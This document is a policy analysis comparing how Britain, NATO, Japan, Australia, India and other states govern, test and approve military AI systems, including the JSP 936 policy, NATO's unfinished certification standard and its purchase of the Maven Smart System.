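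Before approving the software, the Army should see test results from all the conditions in which it will be used. It should also see evidence that the software behaves safely in other conditions, perhaps by warning the analyst when snow covers the ground. Once units have the software, the team must monitor how often it makes mistakes. If the developers retrain it to recognise a new vehicle, they must check that it still recognises the old ones. If the Army later wants to send the alerts directly to a loitering munition, the team must assess the risk again because the scope has changed.

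### What the senior officers do

Each major defence organisation must appoint a RAISO to ensure that all its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The RAISO must also be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

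The Ministry summarised the statements in October 2025. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, from the Army to the nuclear weapons company AWE. According to the report, RAISOs set up the processes through which others test, certify and assure AI. They don't test or certify AI themselves, and are not responsible for the assurance of individual systems. The duty to accept the risk of a transferred system suggests that a RAISO could refuse one, but the report does not mention such a power.

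The UK Ministry of Defence judged its progress to be at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. All the statements listed a lack of qualified staff as the most significant problem. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms and complained that suppliers varied in quality.

The organisations assessed themselves, and the Ministry concluded that each one's governance matched its level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Ministry did not publish the number of AI systems, a breakdown by risk rating, or the number of projects refused or halted. The report promises action on its recommendations, but the public version does not list them.

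*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), an outside review of JSP 936 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, found eight areas of difficulty in the policy's requirements, including what counts as adequate evidence and how people work with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The review concluded that the policy offers a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. It is based on the directive's text rather than on projects, so it shows where teams are likely to struggle but doesn't measure how often they do. The RAISOs' shortage of qualified staff makes its findings more believable.

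### The Ethics Advisory Panel

The Ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and include Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel has no power to make decisions and is not a formal board, according to the Ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. Drone Wars UK (2023), a campaign group, criticised the Ministry for refusing to publish the panel's minutes, which it now publishes.

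The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record presentations to the panel by two early adopters of JSP 936 in May 2024. The Army was setting up an AI centre to help oversee risk and compile an overview of all its AI projects. The Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports the Royal Navy's submarines, planned to add AI to its existing safety and governance processes. It also repeated Britain's commitment to keep human control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Both presentations described preparations, so they are weak evidence that the policy had changed any system.

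At the same meeting, officials asked how to handle AI that troops need urgently. Members answered that shorter testing makes it harder to know how predictable a system is, and that the Ministry might have to compensate by making the system easier to explain. They also questioned giving up robustness and reliability for speed. An explanation may help an operator notice a mistake, but it will not show how often the system makes them, so an urgent purchase still needs some trials and close monitoring once troops have it.

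The panel does not meet often enough to examine many projects. It met in February 2025 and not again until December. In February an official said the Ministry intended to present an analysis of the RAISOs' statements at the next meeting. The December minutes record no such presentation, although the Ministry had published its own summary in October. Members asked to meet more often. The Ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel after the reorganisation.

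### Parliament and the critics

A special committee of the House of Lords studied AI in weapon systems in 2023. The Ministry and some members of the ethics panel gave evidence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The committee's December report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to define autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout the weapons' life cycle and give Parliament a larger role. It also found the Ministry's procurement weak on software and data.

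In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. A definition can become outdated, and a manufacturer can design a weapon to fall just outside it. Without one, however, Parliament cannot count autonomous weapons or hold ministers to promises about them. Approval under JSP 936 depends on risk, so the lack of a definition weakens it less than it would weaken the Pentagon's senior review.

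The House of Commons Defence Committee published an inquiry into the Ministry's AI skills in early 2025. The inquiry found a shortage of AI staff and reported that AI experts had little influence on buying decisions, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke's study for the Washington think tank CSIS. Both parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish their findings but cannot stop a system.

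Criticism grew in autumn 2026 as the new government promised more military AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for stronger safeguards. Overton (2026), at the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, objected in *Britain's military AI revolution* to secrecy and to the Ministry's reliance on private contractors. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) added that the Ministry fails to record civilian harm, which, if true, would undermine the duty to monitor AI in use. A team can count the false alerts that an analyst rejects, but it will not learn about those that led to a strike on civilians unless somebody investigates the strike.

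Another complaint from November is that the Ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Thomas (2026) reported this in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* after a freedom of information request. The Ministry may still be complying with its own policy, because JSP 936 requires staff to label documents made with AI but does not require a central register, and it exempts office tools whose output carries little risk. Without a register, though, the Ministry cannot easily find every document that relied on a model later found to be faulty.

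### How far has buying caught up?

SIPRI (2026) argues that procurement can put commitments on responsible AI into practice, but only if states deliberately design it to. Britain has so far done more to speed up procurement than to design it for this purpose. CSIS reports that in April 2026 the Ministry opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Until then, contracts worth more than £20 million had taken an average of six and a half years to award. AI still goes through an acquisition process that the Ministry designed for ships, tanks and aircraft.

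The Ministry can award contracts faster without testing less, by requiring evidence at each later stage. The standard terms are a bigger problem, because the Ministry wrote its intellectual property conditions for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If the vehicle detector's supplier went bankrupt, the Army might have a working copy but no data to retrain it with. CSIS recommends that suppliers deposit their data and weights with a neutral third party, and give notice before they withdraw or materially change a service.

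Under JSP 936, staff "should consider" access to these materials when they write a contract, so a team could sign one without it and still comply. The Pentagon's pilot projects suggest that many suppliers would then withhold this information. CSIS refers to a "right of access" under JSP 936, which overstates what the policy provides.

The Ministry has begun to build its own testing capacity. Its Defence AI Centre opened the AI Model Arena in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Arena tests models on realistic military tasks, with varied inputs and deliberate attacks. CSIS found that the Arena was not permanent and had no set way to use its results after purchase. For the vehicle detector, the detector's error rate in the Arena could become the baseline for monitoring, and a clear rise in errors could trigger a new test.

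CSIS also wants the Centre to publish the minimum evidence required for each risk rating. A supplier may currently learn that its project is rated "major" without knowing how many trials that requires. The Centre has published a handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how the Ministry expects suppliers to design and assure AI. Minimum standards would go further by giving approvers grounds to reject projects that fell short.

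The study also makes several proposals about updates. Contracts would fund monitoring and retraining, state what triggers a decision to retrain, and name the person who decides. Retraining on new data for the same conditions would go through a quicker approval, while a new design or environment would need a fuller one. Directive 3000.09 does not specify how much change requires a new review. Such criteria would settle this before the supplier has an update to sell.

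### The British and American designs compared

| | Britain, under JSP 936 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged | All Ministry staff, for almost all AI | Weapon developers under Directive 3000.09, and programmes under the operational test manual. The Toolkit is voluntary |
| What they must show | A risk assessment, test results across the intended conditions, and monitoring in use | Realistic tests and, for some autonomous weapons, a file for senior review. Other AI needs a test strategy |
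| Who can refuse | An approver who depends on the risk rating | Any of three officials at each senior review. For other AI, often only the security official |
| Who checks from outside | Parliamentary committees, and a panel that only advises | Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) |

Britain's policy is better for ordinary AI. In Britain the engine model would need a security approval, and an official would also have to consider whether it could harm people.

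The American rules are stronger for the most dangerous weapons, because three officials from different offices must agree. In Britain, approval may come from one senior official, and if a project team rates its risk too low, the project may never reach that official. JSP 936 also gives no role to an independent test office like DOT&E. GAO, an outside auditor, has published findings about ten specific AI systems, whereas the RAISOs' public report gives only general findings about organisations.

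*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) judges the British framework to be a stronger foundation than Directive 3000.09, partly because it says British guidance from 2024 proposes "red-line prohibitions". If this refers to JSP 936, it is misleading. The Ministry declined to list unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does. It thinks almost any concept could be made acceptable with enough human control, so an official who wants to refuse a weapon has to show what is wrong with that particular design.

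Like the Pentagon's directives, JSP 936 is internal policy, so it is no harder to change than they are. In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that they wanted to refresh the Ministry's approach while reaffirming its ethical principles. Panel members advised them to give more weight both to the ethical risks of not using AI and to users' tendency to trust machines too readily. The Ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. It is unclear whether the Ministry has finished one.

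## What has NATO produced?

NATO can set binding rules only for its own headquarters, military commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise. Its 32 member governments each control their own forces and purchases, so NATO cannot order the British Army to follow an equivalent of JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence can order its staff to follow.

### What NATO can require

An ally that buys a drone with AI on board follows its national rules, even if it later sends the drone on a NATO operation. NATO's 2021 strategy states that its six principles do not override existing national or international obligations. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), who interviewed senior NATO officials in Brussels, write in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* that NATO has neither the mandate nor the capacity to monitor how members adopt technology or to enforce its standards.

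NATO still has reasons to publish codes it cannot enforce. Commercial companies now develop much of the technology militaries want, and many of their engineers are reluctant to work on defence. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products. Herzog and Kunertova explain that NATO uses its principles to show such companies that it is trustworthy. They also warn that the whole organisation loses credibility if some members ignore the principles.

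NATO made a firmer promise about its own systems in the 2021 strategy, saying it would conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. This promise does not depend on the consent of individual allies or on any later standard.

### What the review board may do

NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) in October 2022 to turn the principles into something project teams could use. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

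NATO's summary of DARB's mandate lists three jobs. The board writes toolkits for the NATO Enterprise, which allies may choose to use. It guides NATO's own AI projects. The owners of those projects are to assess periodically whether the projects adhere to the principles, and NATO's bodies are to comply with a certification standard "once issued". Finally, the board shares what it learns with allies, who decide whether to act on it.

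The summary does not specify how often project owners must assess themselves, and it does not give DARB the power to reject an assessment or halt a project. It tells the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is a reasonable aim, but a board that can only advise will struggle to argue for a test that delays a project.

| | Self-assessment | Certification standard | Security accreditation |
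|---|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged | Owners of NATO's own AI and data projects | NATO's own bodies, once NATO issues it | Owners of systems on NATO's classified networks |
| What they must show | Their own view of whether the project adheres to the principles | That they followed a set process, though no text is public | That the system is secure |
| Who can refuse | Nobody named | Not public | NATO's Security Accreditation Board |
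| Who checks from outside the project | Nobody named | Not public | NATO's Security Accreditation Board |

NATO planned the certification standard as a "process standard", which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. For software that finds vehicles in satellite images, the standard might require the team to define the intended use, withhold some test images from the developers and record the error rate. As with the Pentagon's Toolkit, a team could meet these requirements even if its software performed poorly.

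A process standard suits NATO because its early AI projects ranged from cyber defence to climate change, and no single error limit would fit them all. But each project still needs a pass mark, and the summary does not specify who sets it.

### What happened to the certification standard?

The standard was DARB's first task. The board began work on February 7, 2023, and NATO expected it to finish the standard by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls and apply to data analysis as well as AI. It was also meant for companies, which could use it to check that their projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

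There is no public sign that NATO has finished, published or applied the standard. In May 2024, almost five months after the deadline, a NATO adviser still described translating the principles into standards as part of DARB's work. The adviser's slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), list the board's creation as a milestone but do not list a finished standard. Two months later, in the summary of its revised AI strategy, NATO said it needed to better understand who tests, accredits and certifies AI so that it could recommend best practices. It would probably have had that understanding already if it had finished a certification standard.

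The latest evidence is NATO's *Innovation and technology* web page, updated on November 30, 2026. Its timeline lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion, even though it lists events as minor as the launch of a web portal. The page still describes DARB as the focal point for governing AI, so NATO does not seem to have abolished the board.

Herzog and Kunertova, however, mention in passing that a "NATO Responsible AI User certification" now backs the AI strategy. No other public source appears to confirm this, and elsewhere in the article they write only that the board was set up to begin work on a standard. They may have meant the planned standard, which NATO had called "user-friendly".

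### A toolkit that outsiders cannot read

NATO does have a toolkit. In late October 2024 Matthew Johnson, then head of responsible AI at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of the US toolkit that matched NATO's principles, data and project life cycle (*Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*). He said this version was not public. The US toolkit's questions are public, but outsiders cannot tell which of them NATO kept or whether any are compulsory.

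Johnson hoped that similar toolkits would eventually let allies accept each other's certificates. If the Netherlands had tested a vehicle detector, for example, Poland might be able to use it without repeating the tests. But Poland would need to see the Dutch results as well as the certificate, to check that the tests covered its own conditions.

American policy has since made this harder. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep to the shared principles. It argues that Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. This is slightly overstated, because the Pentagon has not repealed its five principles and NSPM-11 still requires testing. But the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can now waive many of the department's test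 rules, so an ally can no longer assume that an approved American system has passed all the usual tests and would have to ask which ones the Pentagon had waived.

### Test centres without a standard to test against

In 2021 NATO wrote that national test centres "could support" its work on AI. Its revised strategy of July 2024 called for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) judged the new wording on testing much more detailed and directive than the 2021 wording, though NATO had released only a summary of the new strategy.

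By March 2024, DIANA's network had grown from 90 test centres to 182, spread across 28 countries. The centres serve many kinds of technology, so the total does not show how many can test AI.

The revised strategy also states that allied facilities need to be able to determine whether AI can be used safely and in line with the principles. They would need agreed criteria to do this. Without them, a centre can measure how often a vehicle detector is wrong but cannot determine whether the detector complies with the reliability principle. When NATO was planning the centres, David van Weel, then a senior NATO official, said, "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He expected allies to bring their AI to the centres and verify it against protocols and standards that NATO would set.

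More recently, NATO has concentrated on getting new technology into service quickly. In June 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to do this within 24 months. Under the plan, NATO helps allies accept risk and creates "standards of approval" for new products. Six allies also agreed to set up a network of test ranges, and the Latvian range began its first TEVV campaign, on uncrewed systems, in March 2026.

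In July 2026 NATO launched a pilot catalogue of new products for allies to consider and announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that it has tested. These could give the principles some force without giving NATO power over its members. NATO could refuse to list an AI product that had not met its certification standard, but allies could still buy it elsewhere. NATO's description of the marketplace mentions testing and compatibility but not the principles.

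### NATO buys Maven

NATO's own purchases are the best place to look for the effect of its principles, because NATO can set conditions on what it buys. The most important recent example is the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. Maven combines data from many sources and uses several kinds of AI, including large language models, to help with intelligence, targeting and planning.

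The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on March 25, 2025, six months after outlining the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) called this one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst described the speed as "insane by defence standards". He added that software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is often out of date by then, so the speed of this purchase does not necessarily mean it was careless.

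Allies agreed to buy Maven without a competition. A representative of the command's headquarters, SHAPE, told Janes (2025) that nine NATO countries were already using it in real operations. Their experience was a good reason to expect the software to work. But NATO's reliability principle calls for testing within well-defined uses, and NATO's data and tasks may differ from those countries', so their experience was weaker evidence that Maven met the principle.

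The contract is not public. NATO did not disclose its value, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), and DefenseScoop reported that neither side commented on the terms. In its announcement, NCIA promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the principles, DARB or the certification standard.

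Maven reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reported that the system had met the command's requirements, been tested extensively, including in exercises, and received full security accreditation. The article does not mention the AI principles either. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026), Maven also complies with two NATO standardisation agreements, STANAG 4774 and 4778. These cover how NATO attaches security labels to data, not how AI behaves.

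The public accounts of the exercises contain no error rates. The commander of the Joint Warfare Centre said that Maven automated the scripting of events and the opposing forces' responses in Steadfast Deterrence 2026. This shows that Maven could help run an exercise, but not how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

NATO built more than 50 applications on Maven in 2025. Showing that one application is 95% reliable, with 95% confidence, takes 59 trials without a failure, so testing 50 would take at least 2,950 trials. The actual number could be much lower, because some applications may contain no AI or have no clear right answers. NATO does not appear to have published test results for any of them.

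### Signs of the principles in practice

Maven does have some features that serve the principles. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, told Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* that the system traces where each piece of data came from, how it was processed and when it changed. An analyst can therefore check the data behind a recommendation, as the traceability principle requires, though the recommendation may still be wrong even if the data is sound.

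Staff can also tag an image as "not for targeting", which keeps it out of Maven's targeting tools, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. This is more dependable than telling 10,000 users to remember a rule. NATO also hosts the system on its own servers and controls all software updates, so it can test a new version before anyone uses it.

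David said that NATO's industry partners must be "ethically aligned with NATO's principles" and willing to be transparent about how their algorithms work. He was describing what defence organisations should look for in a supplier, so his answer does not show that Palantir's contract contains such a term.

Updates could be a weak point. Maven can run any AI model and already supports models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta. Before Maven was fully accredited, David said that full accreditation would let NATO add new integrations without repeating the process each time. This may be reasonable for security, but if security accreditation is the only outside check, nobody beyond the task force is required to check new models for mistakes.

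### Why outsiders cannot judge NATO's compliance

NATO may have followed the principles without referring to them, since purchase announcements rarely describe test procedures. If NATO issued the certification standard privately before buying Maven, its staff had to comply with it and may have done so. Even if it never issued the standard, the 2021 promise of a risk or impact assessment and the duty to complete self-assessments still applied. NATO should therefore have at least one document that assesses Maven, and it could publish a summary without revealing anything about targets.

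Secrecy also makes the standard less useful to the people it was meant to help. Companies cannot design products to meet a standard they have not seen, and a British RAISO checking a foreign system would need to know what a NATO certificate covered before relying on it.

NATO does not appear to have explained why it missed the deadline or kept the toolkit private, but it has given reasons for its general approach. It wants DARB to adapt as technology changes and the standard to draw on experience with real projects. It also argues that responsible practices will make allied systems safer, more reliable and easier to connect, giving the alliance an advantage over its rivals.

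David thinks NATO and European countries over-regulate technology, and his task force starts testing without waiting for a standardisation agreement. It tries to show in exercises that a shared system works, so that commanders will demand a common standard. This approach suits standards for exchanging data, because everyone notices when two systems cannot connect. It is less suitable for AI that recommends targets, because a wrong recommendation can look as convincing as a right one. An exercise will reveal such mistakes only if the organisers know the right answers and count how often Maven gets them wrong.

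## What have other countries built?

NATO's review board can only advise, but a national defence ministry can cancel its own projects. Japan's defence ministry has published a procedure under which it cancels a weapon project that fails a legal and policy review. Australia relies on named officials who must accept a system's risks. India has criteria for evaluating military AI and France has opinions from an ethics committee, but neither country has made clear what a project must do to satisfy them.

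### Japan reviews a weapon before work starts

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers defence equipment that uses machine learning, from first concept to the end of development. The defence minister announced it on June 6, 2025, and linked the ministry's interest in AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025).

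*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, describes a planned family of uncrewed ground vehicles that would carry supplies and wounded soldiers, keep watch and destroy enemy robots. To see how the procedure works, suppose the ministry started such a project today.

Officials would first classify the AI by whether its output affects any function with destructive power in the system it belongs to. Route planning for a supply vehicle normally would not affect such a function, so it would count as low-risk and the project office would assess it at ordinary progress meetings. Target recognition for an armed vehicle would go to review because it does affect one. By the same test, software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video is low-risk if it only alerts an analyst. Under Britain's JSP 936, the assessment would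 also cover what happens if the analyst believes a false alert.

Before the project starts, a panel that includes legal experts conducts the legal and policy review by questioning the project office about the concept. For the armed vehicle, the panel would ask how the vehicle will distinguish military targets from civilian ones, how it will avoid excessive civilian harm, and what precautions are possible before and during an attack. The panel also applies Japanese policy, which requires that the weapon not use lethal force "completely without human involvement" and that people be able to operate it within a responsible chain of command. If the panel finds the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it.

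An eligible project counts as high-risk and goes through a technical review at four points: before it starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. Ministry staff with AI expertise carry out the reviews and can consult outside experts. They check seven requirements, covering human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. For the armed vehicle, they might ask before design approval whether an operator can intervene in time, and before testing whether the test data reflect the terrain where units will use the vehicle.

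An appendix matches these requirements with tools from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. The tools include a nine-question survey of how much operators trust a system, and software that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. They are only suggestions in Japan too, but project offices there answer to a panel that can ask for the results.

Japan's legal review comes earlier than the Pentagon's senior review, which a developer can avoid until after building a prototype. Japan's defence ministry set no error rates and requires only that bias and reliability be at an "acceptable level". The published text does not specify who decides a disputed classification, although a wrong classification would keep a weapon out of both reviews. The ministry planned to set out detailed procedures separately, but these do not appear to be public.

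The guideline also does not cover weapons that Japan buys ready-made, or retraining after a system enters service. The ministry expects its project offices to comply, but allows flexibility in how they design each project.

The Japan Times questioned whether ministry officials can do the screening objectively and said the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose. The Pentagon's pilot projects had the same problem with disclosure.

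### A drone that may lose contact with its pilot

The best evidence that the guideline affects real projects is *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026), an August call for proposals from Japan's Ministry of Defense for AI on drones that will fly with the country's next fighter. The ministry treats the guideline's rule on human judgment as a precondition, but explains why it is hard to follow. Bad weather or jamming can delay a person's decision or stop it from reaching the drone. At 900 kilometres an hour, the drone would cover 2.5 kilometres during a ten-second delay.

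The ministry wants AI that can act appropriately before a human decision arrives and explain its reasons in ordinary language. Bidders must be able to develop software that makes its own decisions in air combat with medium-range missiles. The call does not specify whether a drone that has lost contact may fire, which a legal and policy panel would have to decide.

Japan's military aircraft rules require proof that automated functions are safe, and the ministry accepts that existing methods cannot provide enough proof for machine learning. It wants tests that use a variety of measures, along with safety mechanisms and an agreed way to prove compliance. The research has a reference budget of about 602 million yen and runs until March 2029, early enough to inform the drone's later design.

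The scoring rules have no separate criterion for human judgment or safety, while start-ups and similar firms can earn up to 30 of the 100 points for the kind of company they are. Bidders must still address everything in the description, so a proposal that ignored human judgment or safety should fail.

The call shows that officials use the guideline when they define a project, but there appears to be no public record of a completed review. *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進*, an April 2026 report by Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board, an advisory body, said the ministry was only just beginning to make rules for AI in equipment. The board urged the ministry to apply the guideline thoroughly and revise it as units gain experience.

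### Australia makes one official answerable

Australia's work began with a workshop. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, with a notice that they did not represent an official position. According to Defence Connect's *Findings from review into ethical AI use in Defence released*, the participants proposed a checklist, a table of ethical risks and their remedies, and a formal assurance plan, which contractors on larger programmes would write if the ethical risk passed a threshold. The plan would also have given government lawyers material for reviewing new weapons.

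There is no documented requirement to use the method. The military was still reviewing the checklist internally when iTnews reported on it in *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*. Researchers later tried the method in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, but on an "envisioned" command system rather than a real one. Such a trial can show whether the questions make sense, but not whether a contractor with a deadline would answer them honestly.

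In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence released a binding policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). It covers all AI, including frontier models and office systems, from research to decommissioning. The policy applies to the armed forces, the department and the Australian Submarine Agency, but the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber agency, follows its own framework. Staff must use AI lawfully, follow five principles that closely resemble Britain's, and apply controls in proportion to the risk.

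The main control is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is responsible for an AI system at its current stage. If the Australian Army bought the vehicle detector, the officer in charge of the purchase would have to document and accept its risks and limitations, such as a tendency to miss camouflaged vehicles. Before the detector entered service, that officer would have to pass this information to the next Accountable Officer and record the transfer. The new officer would be responsible for training the analysts and choosing how they supervise the software. Officers stay accountable for their own decisions even after changing jobs.

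This would help an investigator more than a tester. The department requires "robust" testing but sets no pass marks, and it does not explain what happens if the next officer refuses to accept the system. Unlike JSP 936, it does not explicitly require a more senior officer for a more dangerous system. Staff working on weapons must ask lawyers as early as possible whether a legal review is necessary.

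Australia has several outside checks, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and an inspector-general for the intelligence agencies, but none of them has to approve an AI system before units use it. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* contrasts this with the United States, where some autonomous weapons need senior approval. It also warns that operators under pressure may drift from weighing evidence to confirming what the software recommends. Australia's policy does not specifically require anyone to test for this.

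### India and France have less to show

India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework on October 17, 2024. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, is to play a key role in implementing it. The framework sets criteria under five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy (DRDO, 2024). Accompanying guidelines list measures for developers and evaluators to take when building and assessing a model.

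The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence satisfies a criterion or who judges that evidence. None of the five headings covers human responsibility, although Pradhan (2025) reports in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* that India supports human accountability in international talks.

Gowri's *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found that India's defence AI rules lack "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and depend on organisations' internal practice. A project that ignores them faces no statutory penalty. Gowri also reports that defence and intelligence organisations build their AI separately, which makes it harder for one to learn from another's failed test. India's defence procurement procedure already has a chapter on software that covers AI projects. The defence ministry could use that chapter to make an ETAI assessment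 a condition of purchase, but Gowri describes no such rule.

France created a defence ethics committee in 2020 to advise the armed forces minister. In 2021 the committee issued an opinion that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some autonomy in weapons under human command. French policy takes the same position, but the government adopted it before the opinion, so it is hard to know how much influence the committee had. The committee cannot approve or stop a project. It is unclear whether any binding French rule requires developers to supply evidence that they have followed its opinion.

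| | What a project must do | When | Who decides | Compulsory? | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Pass legal and technical reviews if the AI affects weapon functions, otherwise assess itself | Before the start and at three later points | Ministry panels | Expected of ministry projects | A call for proposals relies on it |
| Australia | Record risks, controls and changes of Accountable Officer | Throughout the system's life | The Accountable Officer | Yes | None found |
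| India | Assess AI against criteria for five principles | During development and evaluation | Not public | No known enforcement | None found |
| France | Nothing set by the committee itself | Not applicable | The minister, whom the committee advises | No | The opinion matches government policy |

### What is known about China and Israel

China and Israel both use military AI, but neither appears to have published a test manual or an approval procedure for it. China has issued general statements, including a 2021 position paper that called for people to keep control of weapon systems. China has also joined Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons, but it does not publish how it does so. Israel has not joined the Protocol.

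The most specific account of the Israeli army approving an AI system is an April 2024 report in the magazine +972, which cited unnamed intelligence officers. It described Lavender as software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, the army authorised its wide use after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

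If the report is accurate, the army tested the system against a numerical pass mark. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate fairly well. The problem was the pass mark, because it allowed an error rate of about 10%, at which a list of 1,000 people would wrongly include about 100. Outsiders do not know who chose that figure, or whether any official could have rejected it.

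The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) includes replies from both governments. The General Assembly had asked about opportunities and challenges, not test records. Governments listed poor testing procedures among the risks.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It contains ten measures, which Japan's guideline reproduces, and several of them closely follow the Pentagon's own principles. On testing and review, states that endorse it should:

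- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use military AI in line with international law
- have senior officials oversee AI whose use could have serious consequences, including some weapons
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses, and test its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life
- check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features
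- be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off

The Declaration is not legally binding. It has no inspectors, pass marks or penalties, and it asks only that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" be able to audit how developers built a system. An ally that wanted to inspect another country's test results would have to negotiate access separately.

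By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. They include the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Australia and Israel, but not China, Russia or India.

Australia has come closest to reporting that it carries out the Declaration's measures. Its Department of Defence states that its policy implements the Declaration and the REAIM commitments. Japan designed its guideline to be consistent with the Declaration. Both countries have described their rules, but neither has published how many systems it reviewed or rejected, and no other endorser appears to have done so.

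The rules also leave gaps. Japan's guideline covers systems only through development, so the ministry needs another rule to check those that keep learning after units receive them. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive many test rules without telling the allies that endorsed the American text. A country that endorsed the text could publish a yearly count of its reviews, refusals and waivers, which would close part of this gap without revealing secrets.

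### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea led the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military uses of AI beyond weapons. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The 2023 Call to Action was a general statement. The 2024 Blueprint for Action went further by mentioning legal reviews and rigorous testing but set no standard for either.

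Support has weakened. About 60 countries endorsed the 2023 text, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed the 2024 text, but China did not. In 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to press reports, and both the United States and China declined.

India did not sign in 2026 either. DICS's *Military AI Governance*, a page from an Indian exam-coaching company, presents this as a refusal to accept unequal rules and compares it with India's rejection of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is weak because that treaty legally bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, while the REAIM texts do not bar any country from having AI. India might still worry that a voluntary text would become the basis for a treaty.

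UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits REAIM and the Declaration with widening a debate that had focused on autonomous weapons. Both helped build support for the first UN resolution on military AI, adopted in December 2024. The Dutch foreign ministry also set up an expert commission, GC REAIM, whose report *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives guidance on risks and governance.

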